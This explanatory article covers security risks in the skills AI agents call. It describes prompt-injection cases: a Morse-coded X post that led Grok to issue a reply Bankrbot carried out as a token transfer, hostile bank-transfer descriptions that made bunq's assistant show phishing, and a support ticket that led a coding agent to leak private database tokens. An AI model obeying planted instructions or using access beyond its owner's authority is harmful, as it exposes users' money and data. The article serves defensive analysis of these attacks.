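# Security risks in the skills that AI agents call: prompt injection, privilege escalation and unsafe actions

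## What agent skills are and what rights they carry

An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it choose and carry out actions over several steps. The model itself produces only text, so the agent acts through skills, which are modules it can call or load. A skill may query a database, call a web service, send an email, run code on a laptop or make a payment. Most security problems with skills arise because a skill acts with somebody's rights, while the agent decides when and how to use it based on what it has read, some of which may come from strangers.

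Skills are now common. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created one popular format for them in 2025. According to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026), developers had published 1 million skills in that format by October 2026, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. The announcement gives no method for either count.

### The agent's loop

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can issue refunds. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, gives the order number and asks for the money back. The agent then works in a loop:

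1. The program puts text in front of the model: the shop's standing instructions (the "system prompt"), the customer's email, and a list of the available skills with a description of each.
2. The model writes an action request. This is a short piece of structured text that names an operation and the values to use, here "look up order" and the number 4417.
3. The program finds the request in the model's output and passes it to the skill, which runs the query against the order database.
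4. The answer comes back as text (one lamp, 40 dollars, delivered on Tuesday), and the program adds it to what the model has already read.
5. The model reads the longer text and writes its next request, a refund of 40 dollars on order 4417. The loop ends when the model writes a reply to the customer instead of another request.

The model only writes text. Ordinary code turns that text into actions on the database or the payment service, so that code is the last place where anyone can stop a bad request. The shop's instructions, the customer's email and the database's answer all reach the model as text in one stream. A person reading the same material would know that only the shop may set refund policy, but the model has to infer this and can get it wrong.

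A skill's refusals also go back to the model. Under the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard described below, programs should pass a skill's error messages to the model so that it can correct the values and try again. This is useful when a date is in the wrong format, but it also means that a skill that refuses a refund of 400 dollars may next receive two requests for 200 dollars each, so a limit on single requests may not be enough.

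### Servers with typed operations, folders with instructions

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to outside programs. An MCP server is a program that offers skills through this standard. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers these skills, describes how agents use them. The program running the agent first requests a list of skills from the server. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which formally specifies the values the skill takes and their types. The model selects a skill, the program sends the request, and the server's result goes back to the model. In the specification's example, a weather skill takes one required value, a location, and a request for New York returns the temperature and cloud conditions.

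For the shop, the schema would require an order number and an amount, and it could also cap the amount. The server can then reject a request that lacks the order number or has a word where the amount should be. The schema can't establish whether the shop owes this customer this refund, because that depends on facts outside the request, such as who is asking, what they paid and whether they have already been refunded. Checking those facts takes a policy check, which is ordinary code outside the model that decides whether an action request may run.

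The specification places that duty mainly on the server, which "must" validate all inputs and control access. The agent's program "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, but this is only a recommendation, so a program that never asks doesn't break the standard. The current draft of the Model Context Protocol keeps the same division.

Skill packages are looser. Each is a folder, and Agent Skills' *Specification*, the official definition of the format, requires only one file in it, SKILL.md. A header gives a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. Below it, the author writes instructions in ordinary language, in any form. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates. A refund package might contain the shop's returns policy, a separate page on damaged goods, and a script that calculates the refund, and someone who can't program could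 write most of it.

An agent with two hundred packages cannot keep them all in view, since a model can take in only so much text at once. It therefore loads them in three stages:

1. Name and description. The agent loads these at startup for every installed package, at a cost of roughly 100 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one).
2. Instructions. When a task seems to match a description, the agent reads the whole body of that SKILL.md. The specification recommends keeping it under 5,000 tokens.
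3. Further files and scripts. The agent opens or runs these only when the task calls for them.

Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the article that launched the format, describes a skill for PDF documents. The skill keeps its form-filling instructions in a separate file, which the agent reads only when it has a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts the form's fields, and the agent can run the script without reading it.

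Loading skills in stages also creates security risks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the format, points out that the model chooses among packages by their descriptions, which are written by the packages' own authors. An author can therefore word a description to get the package loaded more often. The paper also notes that in the third stage the model receives a script's output but not its code. Even a model that is good at recognising harmful code can't do so unless it opens the file first.

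Some programs give skills additional ways to run code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, just loading a skill's instructions can run code on the machine. An author can mark commands inside SKILL.md, and the program runs them and replaces them with their output before the model reads the instructions. Anthropic's documentation describes this as a way to supply fresh data, such as the latest changes to a project. Administrators can switch it off for skills that users install.

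### How the declared limits loosened

Anthropic introduced skill packages on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) called the specification "deliciously tiny" and "quite heavily under-specified". On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the format to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation body that already managed MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). By then more than 70 agent platforms supported skill packages, including ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The roadmap Anthropic proposed at the handover still listed versioned releases as future work, along with security guidance for people who write and install skills.

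ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to April 2024, let the model use outside services under restrictions that the skill format dropped. Each plugin had a manifest, a formal list of the operations the model could request and the types of value each one took. If the manifest listed only "search flights" and "get price", the model could request nothing else. The plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, not on the user's machine. OpenAI reviewed plugins before publication, and users switched them on for one conversation at a time.

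Li and colleagues use plugins as their reference point and rate them as safe by design on every property that the specification fixes, including the separation of instructions from data. The rating for that separation looks generous, because a manifest limits only the requests the model can make. A plugin's response still came back as text for the model to read, and text can carry instructions. Their comparison does hold for declared operations, since a reviewer could see every request the model could make by reading the manifest.

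Plugins did not last, and Li and colleagues attribute their low uptake to the programming skill they required and to the fact that a list of remote operations cannot express a procedure with many steps. MCP kept typed operations but dropped compulsory review and allowed servers to run on the user's own computer. Skill packages then replaced the typed list with prose. Each change made skills easier to write and share but removed something a reviewer could have relied on.

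### Whose rights a skill uses

When a skill acts, another system has to accept the action, and it does so because the skill presents rights that usually belong to the user, a service account or whoever holds a stored key.

A script in a skill package often has the user's rights. If a support worker at the shop installs a package on a laptop, the script may be able to open any file the worker can open, including saved passwords. The script's access depends on the runtime, the program that runs the agent. Li and colleagues note that the same SKILL.md runs inside a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) when a developer uses it through Anthropic's Claude API, but with the user's full rights on the machine under Claude Code. Claude Code has since gained optional modes that limit access to files and the network, so a claim about what skills can reach applies only to a particular installation.

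A service account is an account that belongs to a program. The shop's MCP server might use one to reach the order database, and because the server handles every customer, the account can probably read every customer's orders. A stored key is a secret string in a configuration file. The payment company accepts any request that carries the shop's key, if the key permits it. The company can use the key to identify the shop, but not to tell which employee, customer or sentence in an email triggered the request.

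In both arrangements, the skill has more power than the person whose message started the loop. The refund skill can take money out of the shop's account, which the customer with the broken lamp cannot do. That is the skill's purpose, and it is fine as long as some part of the system determines whom the skill is acting for and what that person is entitled to.

Under the Model Context Protocol, a server may show different callers different operations, according to the authorization that comes with each request. The specification also advises treating an identifier that a model carries from one request to the next, such as a shopping basket number, as "a name, not a capability". In the shop example, knowing order number 4417 should never be enough to get a refund on it, and the server should check the caller's authorization every time. But this advice is design guidance, and a server can comply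 with the protocol without following it.

### The consent gap

People who install a skill package believe they are agreeing to something in particular. Li and colleagues give a notation for the distance between that belief and the facts. Let *A* be the set of all actions available to the agent: reading and writing files, making network calls, starting other programs. Let *D* be the set of actions that a package declares, in its description and in any optional fields of its header. *D* lies inside *A*. Nothing in the specification requires *D* to be complete, and nothing obliges a runtime to keep the package within it. The package's instructions can therefore direct the agent towards any action in *A*, and the consent gap is what remains after taking away the declared part:

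consent gap = *A* \ *D* (everything in *A* that is not in *D*)

For example, a package may be described as a tool for extracting text from PDF files. *D* then contains reading PDFs and writing out the results. On an ordinary laptop, *A* also contains reading the keys that log a developer in to company servers, sending files to an outside address, and editing the files that give the agent its standing instructions at the start of each session. The description mentions none of these three actions, so they all fall in the gap between *D* and *A*.

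Li and colleagues add that the approval lasts for all later sessions, covers both reversible and irreversible actions, and is tied to the package's identity, so consent given to the earlier version also applies to a changed one.

The notation is useful but looks more exact than it is. *D* is mostly prose, and readers could disagree about whether "extracts text from PDF files" includes downloading a PDF from the web. *A* varies with the runtime, and a sandbox shrinks it. Li and colleagues also write as if installation granted all of *A* without further approval, which is too strong for at least one major runtime. In Claude Code, the user's permission settings still govern any tool that the package does not list, so the user may well see a prompt before a drastic action.

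*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of packages in public marketplaces, defines the consent gap differently from Li and colleagues, as the mismatch between what users approve and what skills actually do. By that definition, an honest package has no gap. Li and colleagues count what a package could do, so an honest package and a malicious one can have exactly the same gap. Their definition suits an assessment of how much harm is possible, while Liu and colleagues' is closer to what someone scanning a marketplace for bad packages wants to find.

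One optional field in the header, allowed-tools, looks at first like a remedy. An author lists the tools a package needs, and a reader might expect the runtime to block the rest. (A "tool" here is a basic ability of the agent, such as reading a file or running a command.) Agent Skills defines the field differently, as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", and marks it as experimental, with support that may vary. It does vary:

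- Docker's agent treats its version of the field as a limit, at least for skills that run as a separate sub-agent. Such a skill gets only the tools on the list.
- Mistral's coding agent, Vibe, reads the field and does not enforce it. According to Mistral's *Skills*, a package there can call any tool that the active agent allows.
- Claude Code lets the agent use the listed tools without asking the user, and every other tool stays available under the user's ordinary settings. Anthropic warns that a package "can grant itself broad tool access" in this way.
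- Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, used to ignore the field, and Li and colleagues describe it so. Anthropic's current documentation has the kit accept the field for pre-approval, as Claude Code does.

So the same line in the same file can restrict what a package can do, change nothing, or remove a permission prompt. A user who wants a real limit has to set it outside the package. Claude Code has deny rules for this, and Mistral advises restricting the agent's own tools and permissions.

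### Injection, escalation and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions against the wishes of the user or operator. It is direct when the attacker addresses the agent, as when a customer types a message into a shop's chat window that persuades the agent to ignore its refund limit. It is indirect when the text is in material the agent reads, as when the agent obeys instructions in a product review while summarising reviews for someone else. An indirect attack requires access only to something the agent will read, not to the agent itself.

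Programmers can reliably prevent a similar weakness in databases by sending the fixed form of a query through one channel and the values through another, so that the database never treats a value as part of the command. Li and colleagues observe that skill packages have no second channel. A SKILL.md file consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, and anything the agent reads while following them is the same kind of text, so a runtime has no firm basis for identifying and refusing instructions from the wrong source.

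Privilege escalation occurs when a person, text or program gets the effect of rights it was never given. A trainee who may only view orders escalates privileges by getting the support agent to issue a refund, even without breaking into anything. In their survey, Liu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for patterns in a package that raise its access beyond its stated purpose, such as commands that run with administrator rights. Their figures therefore count suspicious contents in packages, not people who gained rights they should not have had.

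Privilege escalation often happens through a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own rights for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so it had permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to put some of its output, and when one of them named the billing file, the compiler used its own permission to overwrite a file the user had no right to change.

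An agent's skill is much like a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, when it refunds an order because an email told the agent to. The Model Context Protocol's *security best practices* list the confused deputy first among the attacks they describe. The problem is hard for the skill to handle because a misled agent still sends well-formed requests. This is the main reason to treat an action request as untrusted input, which is data that a program must check before acting on it.

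In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. The shop could follow it by giving the refund skill a payment key that can only return money to the card that paid for an order. A deceived agent then could not send the shop's money to a stranger, but it might still refund a lamp that was never broken, and a policy check would have to catch that.

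The shop can work out which rights a refund requires because the operation is well defined. This is harder for a skill package. A company can put the package in a sandbox, but Li and colleagues point out that neither the user nor an auditing program can tell whether the sandbox is restrictive enough, because the format doesn't require the author to state what the package needs.

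## The Grok and Bankr transfer: one agent's reply taken as a payment order

On 4 May 2026 a stranger on the social network X obtained 3 billion crypto tokens without stealing a password or key. The stranger got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to write a public reply that read like a payment order. Bankrbot, a bot that moves money on instructions written in ordinary language, carried it out. Grok's reply was the action request, and Bankrbot was the skill. Bankrbot was a confused deputy because it used its access to a wallet on behalf of someone who had no right to the money.

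### Why a chatbot had a wallet

Bankr, the company behind the bot, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with its service, and it created one for Grok's account. Bankr's founder, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that no one at xAI administered the wallet.

The tokens go back to March 2025, when an X user asked Grok to suggest a name for a new token that Bankr would create. Grok proposed DebtReliefBot, or DRB. According to ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok*, DRB was the largest of 17 tokens created through Grok's exchanges with the bot. Trading in such tokens earned the wallet linked to Grok more than half a million dollars in fees, according to CoinGlass' *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X*. Bankr recognised the danger a year before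 the theft and stopped its bot from responding to Grok. The founder explained at the time that Grok "was not built to responsibly manage its own wallet".

### The order of events

The fullest account is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, which gives four steps:

1. The wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique crypto token that Bankr treats as a membership card. Holding it reportedly widened the wallet's transfer rights.
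2. The attacker posted a message on X with a payment instruction hidden in Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and published the result as a reply in plain English, which included the tag that alerts Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot read the reply as an order and sent 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address.

The recipient quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, and the attacker's X profile disappeared within minutes.

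The injection was direct for Grok and indirect for Bankrbot, which received the hostile text through Grok's reply. Grok decoded a puzzle, as people often ask it to, and needed no wallet skill of its own to cause the payment.

Accounts give the same number of tokens but different dollar values. BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*, which summarises an analysis by the blockchain security firm SlowMist, gives $174,570. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000, and OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives $150,000 to $200,000. Each token was worth about six thousandths of a cent at SlowMist's figure, so a small difference in the assumed price changes the total by thousands of dollars.

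### What remains uncertain

The encoded post is no longer on X. CryptoSlate could not examine it and relied on other people's descriptions, so the exact wording that led to Grok's reply is unknown.

It is also unclear who supplied the membership token. CryptoSlate reports that the attacker found it already in the wallet, while BeInCrypto says the attacker gave it to the wallet. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says the attacker reportedly sent it before the encoded message. Giskard (2026), an AI security company, also says the attacker sent it, and adds that the token let the agent bypass the standard transfer limits. The last two accounts are not fully independent, because the database entry lists Giskard's article as one of its two reports.

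Whether the attacker sent the token affects how the attack is classified. If the attacker did, an outsider could widen a wallet's rights just by sending something to it, without anyone's approval, which would be privilege escalation before any language model was involved. If the wallet already held the token, it had more rights than anyone needed it to have, which is a failure of least privilege.

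BitcoinWorld calls the wallet custodial, meaning that Bankr held the keys, but Bankr denies having custody of it or holding its keys. The dispute matters more for liability than for the choice of defence. BeInCrypto reports that Bankr signed and broadcast the transfer. If so, Bankr's system could also have refused the transfer, regardless of who had custody.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the money was returned and that the rest would be discussed with DRB's community, while BitcoinWorld puts the returned share at 80% to 88%. Some accounts describe the remainder as an informal bug bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw. The DRB Task Force, a group that disputes Bankr's account, called the case theft and said the attacker offered to return 80% only after the community had obtained the attacker's personal details. If that is right, the recovery depended on identifying the attacker, and someone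 who had stayed anonymous might have kept all the money.

### The lost block and its replacement

0xDeployer said that an earlier version of Bankr's agent had a hardcoded block on replies from Grok to stop one language model from injecting instructions into another. Bankr left the block out when it rewrote the agent.

Bankr has since added a stronger block on Grok's account. This closes the route the attacker used, but it covers only that account, and another chatbot that posts on X and has a Bankr wallet could have the same problem. Bankr also pointed wallet owners to optional controls that restrict which internet addresses may use an API key (a stored key for programs that connect to Bankr), limit what a key permits, or switch off orders sent through replies on X.

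Restrictions on keys would probably not have helped here, since the order arrived as a public post. The switch for X replies would have stopped the transfer, but someone has to turn it on, and Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI to do so. Wallets without an active owner therefore need safe default settings.

### Why an agent's output cannot prove authority

Bankr had a kind of identity check, in that the order really came from Grok's account. That check is reasonable for most people's accounts, since the person who posts usually owns the money. But Grok's account publishes text that strangers ask for, so its posts don't reliably show what the wallet's owner wants.

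The general argument has four steps:

1. A model's output depends on everything it has read.
2. If an attacker wrote any of that text, the attacker may have shaped the output.
3. A request to send tokens can look exactly the same whether the owner or an attacker caused it. The output therefore cannot prove that anyone with authority asked for the action.
4. A skill that needs proof of authority must get it from somewhere the attacker's text could not have changed, such as the user's login, the company's own records, a stored rule or a signature.

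The argument holds even if most requests from an agent are honest, because it concerns only how much a request can prove. It is weaker for an agent that reads only what its owner types, because an attacker then can't get text to it. But such an agent can't summarise email or look something up on the web, which are among the main reasons for having one. The last step also fails if the agent can edit the stored rule, because an attacker who can steer the agent could have it change the rule and then make the payment.

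The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, covers the problem in two entries of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2025). "Improper output handling" means passing a model's output to other software without enough validation. OWASP advises developers to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions. "Excessive agency" means a system can do damage in response to unexpected or manipulated output because it has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. OWASP's advice for this includes enforcing authorization in the systems that carry out the action, instead of letting the model decide what is allowed.

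Both entries apply to Bankr, but excessive agency explains more of what went wrong, and Giskard uses that label for the final step. Narrow validation checks for malformed or dangerous text, but the decoded reply was an ordinary payment order like those Bankr's customers are supposed to write. CryptoSlate suggests that a filter could have caught replies resembling commands before Grok published them. That might have stopped this post, but xAI would have to track the command format of every bot that reads X. Bankr needed only to check whether this wallet was allowed to send this amount to this address.

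### The cost of checking

If a person has to approve everything an agent does, the agent saves little work, and the person may stop reading the prompts. An automated policy check needs the user's attention only when it refuses something, and it can leave harmless actions alone. CryptoSlate proposes separate modes in which an agent may study markets and suggest trades freely, but needs fresh confirmation and a limit on the amount before it spends.

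Companies that provide wallets for agents already offer such limits. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month by default. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24 hours. Over 30 days, Bankr's default allows 150 times as much as Circle's, so there is no agreed figure for a safe allowance.

The objection still partly holds for new recipients. A list of approved recipients works well for a company that pays the same suppliers every month, but badly for a shopping agent meant to find shops its owner has never used. In Bankr's system, a newly approved address must by default wait 24 hours before it can receive money. This helps protect against theft but rules out buying from a new shop the same day, which may be why Bankr leaves the list off by default. A useful trading agent may also need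 a high limit, which increases the amount its owner could lose. Bankr's developer documentation suggests a limit of $500 to $5,000 a day for a trading bot on a server.

### Whether better models will remove the need

Another objection is that external checks will become unnecessary because models are getting better at recognising planted instructions. There is some evidence of improvement. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), a paper on a guard that checks transactions before a crypto wallet signs them, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku on the same ten wallet tasks. Six of the tasks contained indirect injections, and Opus resisted five of them, including a false invoice and a request to hand over ownership of a contract.

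Both models failed on the remaining case, proposing to send a deposit to a fake bridge (a service that moves tokens between blockchains) that the researchers had placed in the documentation. A list of approved addresses and the paper's own guard both blocked the deposit. When the researchers ran a scripted version of the same case, two variants of a language-model judge allowed the deposit, so using another model as the check would not have been enough. Haiku also reported that it had tried to follow two other injections, which the safety filter of the program running it blocked.

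The test had only one attempt per model and task, which is too few for a reliable attack success rate. The researchers also told the models, truthfully, that they were working on a research testbed, which may have made the models more careful than they would be with real money. The fake bridge is a hard case for any model because using a bridge can be reasonable, and a false address in documentation looks much like a real one. A better model may notice more inconsistencies, but it can't verify a fact without a trustworthy source.

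Attackers can also try again. Suppose a model resists 99.9% of attempts, and suppose for simplicity that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999^*n*

which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts. Posting a thousand messages costs very little compared with a wallet that holds $170,000. Better models do reduce the number of successful attacks, and it makes sense to use them, but a payment skill still needs a limit on what a single success can cost.

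Such a limit also helps when there is no attacker. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that sent about 52 million tokens, which its operator valued at about $450,000, to a stranger who had asked for roughly $320. Reports described the transfer as an error. The paper proposes comparing an agent's recorded payments with a cap and a list of recipients that its operator has registered beforehand. The comparison gives the same result for Lobstar Wilde's mistake as for the Grok theft because it depends only on the recipient and the amount, not on why the agent made the payment.

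### A policy check worked through

Suppose the owner of a wallet like Grok's had set two rules. The wallet may pay only recipients on an approved list, and it may send no more than $500 a day in total. Let *A* be the approved list, *r* the recipient in the action request, *x* the dollar value of the payment, and *S* the total that the wallet has already sent that day. The skill makes the payment only if

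*r* is in *A*, and *S* + *x* ≤ 500

With nothing yet sent that day, the check gives these results:

| Action request | Recipient approved? | Within $500? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 to a listed supplier | Yes | Yes | Paid |
| $600 to a listed supplier | Yes | No | Refused |
| $500 to a stranger | No | Yes | Refused |
| 3 billion DRB, about $174,570, to a stranger | No | No | Refused |

The recipient rule would have stopped the transfer of 4 May, because the attacker's address is not on the approved list. The spending limit would have stopped it too. Having both is useful because either may fail. For example, an owner may never switch on the approved list, or may add a wrong address to it.

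If the daily limit is the only safeguard that holds, the attacker can still take $500 each day. The owner could lose at most $1,500 over three days, less than 1% of the actual theft, and stealing the full amount would take 350 days. The possible loss is the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before someone notices, so a limit works much better if someone checks the account now and then.

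Several details decide whether a limit like this works in practice:

- The total has to cover all requests, because of the problem of split refunds in the shop example.
- A limit that resets at midnight allows $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Bankr avoids this by counting the previous 24 hours.
- The skill needs a price to convert tokens into dollars. If Bankr cannot get a price while a limit is on, it rejects the transaction.
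- The agent must not be able to change the rules. Bankr's wallet settings require the owner to log in on the web, and an API key cannot alter them.

Bankr enforces these settings when it broadcasts a transaction, whether the order came through chat, an agent or a program. This is a better place for a rule than inside the agent, where a rewrite can remove it, as happened with the block on Grok. The $500 limit should have blocked the transfer if it had applied to Grok's wallet on 4 May, so either Bankr introduced it later or the wallet was exempt. An exemption would fit Giskard's claim that the membership token lifted the standard limits.

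The policy check still can't detect whether the owner wanted a particular payment. If an attacker persuades the agent to pay a listed supplier $400 for goods nobody ordered, the payment will pass both rules. The rules limit the damage, as read-only rights limit what a query can do to a database.

### The bunq test, where the target was the customer

Spending limits don't help when the harmful output is a message to a person. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of this kind at bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The account comes from their employer, Blue41, a security company that worked with bunq.

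In the test, the attacker sent a bank customer €0.02 and put hostile text in the transfer's description. When the customer later asked the bank's assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the assistant retrieved the descriptions, and the hostile text led it to show a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again. The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions, which makes it more believable than an ordinary phishing email.

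No payment skill malfunctioned. The assistant read transactions at the customer's request, so a check on the action request would have found nothing wrong. The attacker wanted to use the assistant to reach the customer, who had the rights to the account. The assistant's output was untrusted input for the customer too, but customers have little reason to doubt a message inside their own bank's app.

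The bank already had guardrails to detect prompt injection, but they missed this text because, on its own, it looked like ordinary transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme conclude that such filters are not enough without other controls. A security company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the filter did fail in this test.

They discussed possible fixes with bunq, including giving the assistant fewer untrusted fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links in its answers and monitoring its output. They report that they and the bank confirmed that bunq's chosen fixes resolved the problem. Restricting links is the closest equivalent to a list of approved recipients. Ordinary code can block links to sites the bank doesn't control, however convincing the surrounding message.

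### What a signed payment mandate proves

A spending limit doesn't show whether the user agreed to a particular purchase. Signed payment mandates are meant to provide that evidence. The best-known design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025. Version 0.2, from April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* takes much the same view of agents as the argument above. It says that when a language model handles a party's communication, "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". It therefore requires all validation to happen in deterministic code. The user must give consent through a "trusted surface", an interface that shows them what they are agreeing to and must not rely on a language model.

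A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy particular goods, and a Payment Mandate shows those handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Both rely on digital signatures, which reveal any later change to the signed data and link that data to the holder of a secret key.

When the user is present, a purchase runs as follows:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs the resulting checkout, which includes the goods and the price.
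2. The agent prepares both mandates. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the checkout changes.
3. The trusted surface shows the purchase to the user, who approves it. The signature comes either from the user's own credential or from a key held by a provider that the verifiers trust.
4. The payment side and the merchant verify the mandates before the purchase goes through.

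If the user will be away, they approve "open" mandates in advance. These contain constraints on the purchase and name the agent's public key. The agent later signs "closed" mandates for a specific purchase, and the other parties check that it falls within the constraints. The division of checks is:

| Party | What it verifies |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The Checkout Mandate is valid, its hash matches the checkout, and the purchase meets any constraints |
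| Credential provider, which supplies the means of payment | The Payment Mandate is valid and meets any constraints |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment credential is meant for this checkout |

Suppose a user signs a constraint that allows one desk lamp for up to $50. If a hostile product page persuades the agent to buy a $400 lamp, the verifiers refuse the purchase because it breaks the constraint. If the page persuades the agent to buy a poor lamp for $49 from the attacker's own shop, and the user didn't think to restrict which shops the agent may use, the verifiers accept the purchase because it is within what the user signed.

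A mandate requirement would have stopped an order like Grok's, because a public reply does not contain the required signature. The comparison is only partial, because AP2's first version supports card-style payments and digital currencies are planned for later, according to its overview. Cards also have established ways to dispute a charge, and AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence, whereas a crypto transfer is usually final once the wallet broadcasts it.

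Published tests suggest that mandates offer fairly narrow protection. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of AP2 version 0.1, observes that the protocol gives strong guarantees about what is executed but does not constrain how the agent decides. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reports that injections in tests of version 0.1 manipulated product rankings and leaked user data despite signed mandates. It also cites separate work that found ways to reuse mandates or attach them to a different context without detection. Version 0.2 added defences against reuse.

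Aviv and colleagues then examined version 0.2. They catalogued 48 threats and rated eight as high-risk in at least one of five ways of deploying the protocol. No complete public deployment was available, so they built their own testbed and ran five demonstrations, which covered all eight high-risk threats along with mitigations. The results show that the attacks are possible, but don't measure how often they would succeed against a commercial service.

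Their main finding is that an attacker may not need to forge a signature. Product listings, messages from other agents and the results of skills all influence the mandate before anyone signs it, and AP2 does not protect that material. A manipulated agent can then obtain a valid signature on a purchase the user did not intend. The user may still notice the problem on the trusted surface if they are present, but otherwise the constraints have to catch it. The protocol also allows one company to play several or all of the five roles, so the separate checks may all depend on the same company's software.

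Mandates therefore work best alongside spending limits and some protection for the agent's decisions before the signature. CaMeL, for example, keeps a trusted plan separate from untrusted data.

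## The Supabase demonstration: a support ticket that reached private tables

An agent that reads strangers' text and has broad access to a database can leak private records. General Analysis, an AI security company, demonstrated this in mid-2025 with Supabase, a database hosting service for app developers. A customer's support ticket contained instructions aimed at a developer's coding agent. The agent followed the instructions and copied secret keys from a private table into the ticket, where the customer could read them.

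The demonstration was a constructed test, not a theft. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* calls the scenario imagined. Supabase's official response, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), says that there had been no reported case of a customer leaking data through MCP. Some later accounts are less clear. For example, *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, calls the demonstration the "Supabase Incident", which can suggest that someone really lost data.

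### Row-level security

Supabase runs on PostgreSQL, an open-source database system. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that PostgreSQL makes two checks before allowing access to a table. It checks grants to determine whether a role (a database identity with its own rights) may read from or write to the table at all. It also checks policies to determine which rows the role may read or write, which is called row-level security. A policy works like an extra condition that the database adds to every query.

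Suppose two customers, Ana and Ben, have written to a support desk. The table of messages has a policy that customers may see only their own rows. Ana, Ben and a role called service_role each ask for every message in the table:

| Message | Written by | Ana receives it | Ben receives it | service_role receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "My invoice is wrong" | Ana | Yes | No | Yes |
| "I can't log in" | Ben | No | Yes | Yes |
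| "It works now, thanks" | Ben | No | Yes | Yes |

Ana can't get Ben's messages by rewording her query, because the database applies the condition whatever she writes. If a developer turns on row-level security and forgets to write a policy, ordinary roles get no rows.

The service_role ignores the policies. Supabase provides it for a developer's own server code, which often needs to work across all customers. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* notes that a backup that silently left out rows could be disastrous, which is a good reason to allow some way around the policies. Supabase's *Securing your data* warns developers to keep the service role key secret and use it only on the backend. In the demonstration, the customer never obtained the key, but an agent that was using it read the customer's message.

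### Whose rights each step used

The developer worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, which reached the database through Supabase's MCP server. The demonstration ran as follows:

1. The customer filed a ticket through the public support form. The database allowed this because customers may create their own tickets and messages.
2. The developer asked the agent to show the latest tickets.
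3. The agent queried the ticket tables, and the customer's text came back as part of the result.
4. The model treated that text as instructions and requested the contents of a private table of integration tokens, which are keys that connect an app to other services.
5. The model then requested an insert, which added the tokens to the ticket as a new message.
6. The customer opened the ticket again and read them.

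Pomerium's *When AI Has Root*, an analysis by a company that sells access controls for agents, sets out the roles involved. Together with Supabase's documentation, it gives this picture:

| Who | What their rights allowed | Could read the tokens? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Create a ticket and messages, and see the replies | No |
| Support worker | Read and answer tickets | No |
| Developer | Administer the project | Yes |
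| Agent's key (service_role) | Read and write every row, whatever the policies | Yes |

If the support worker had followed the instructions in the ticket, the database would have blocked them from seeing the tokens. The agent posed a greater risk than the worker because it had permissions that support work didn't require.

Pomerium points out that the agent violated no database permission. The read and the insert were both valid queries from an authorised account, so the database was right, under its own rules, to run them. It was also right to show the customer the new message, which belonged to the customer's ticket. Separating a query's values from its fixed form would not have helped, because the model read the customer's text and wrote new queries, so the text didn't have to break out of an existing one.

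Willison and Pomerium say that the agent bypassed row-level security, while Supabase says that MCP does not bypass it and that the protections "remain fully enforced". Supabase adds that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did here. The accounts differ because one of the database's rules exempts service_role, so the database could enforce its rules and still leave the tokens unprotected.

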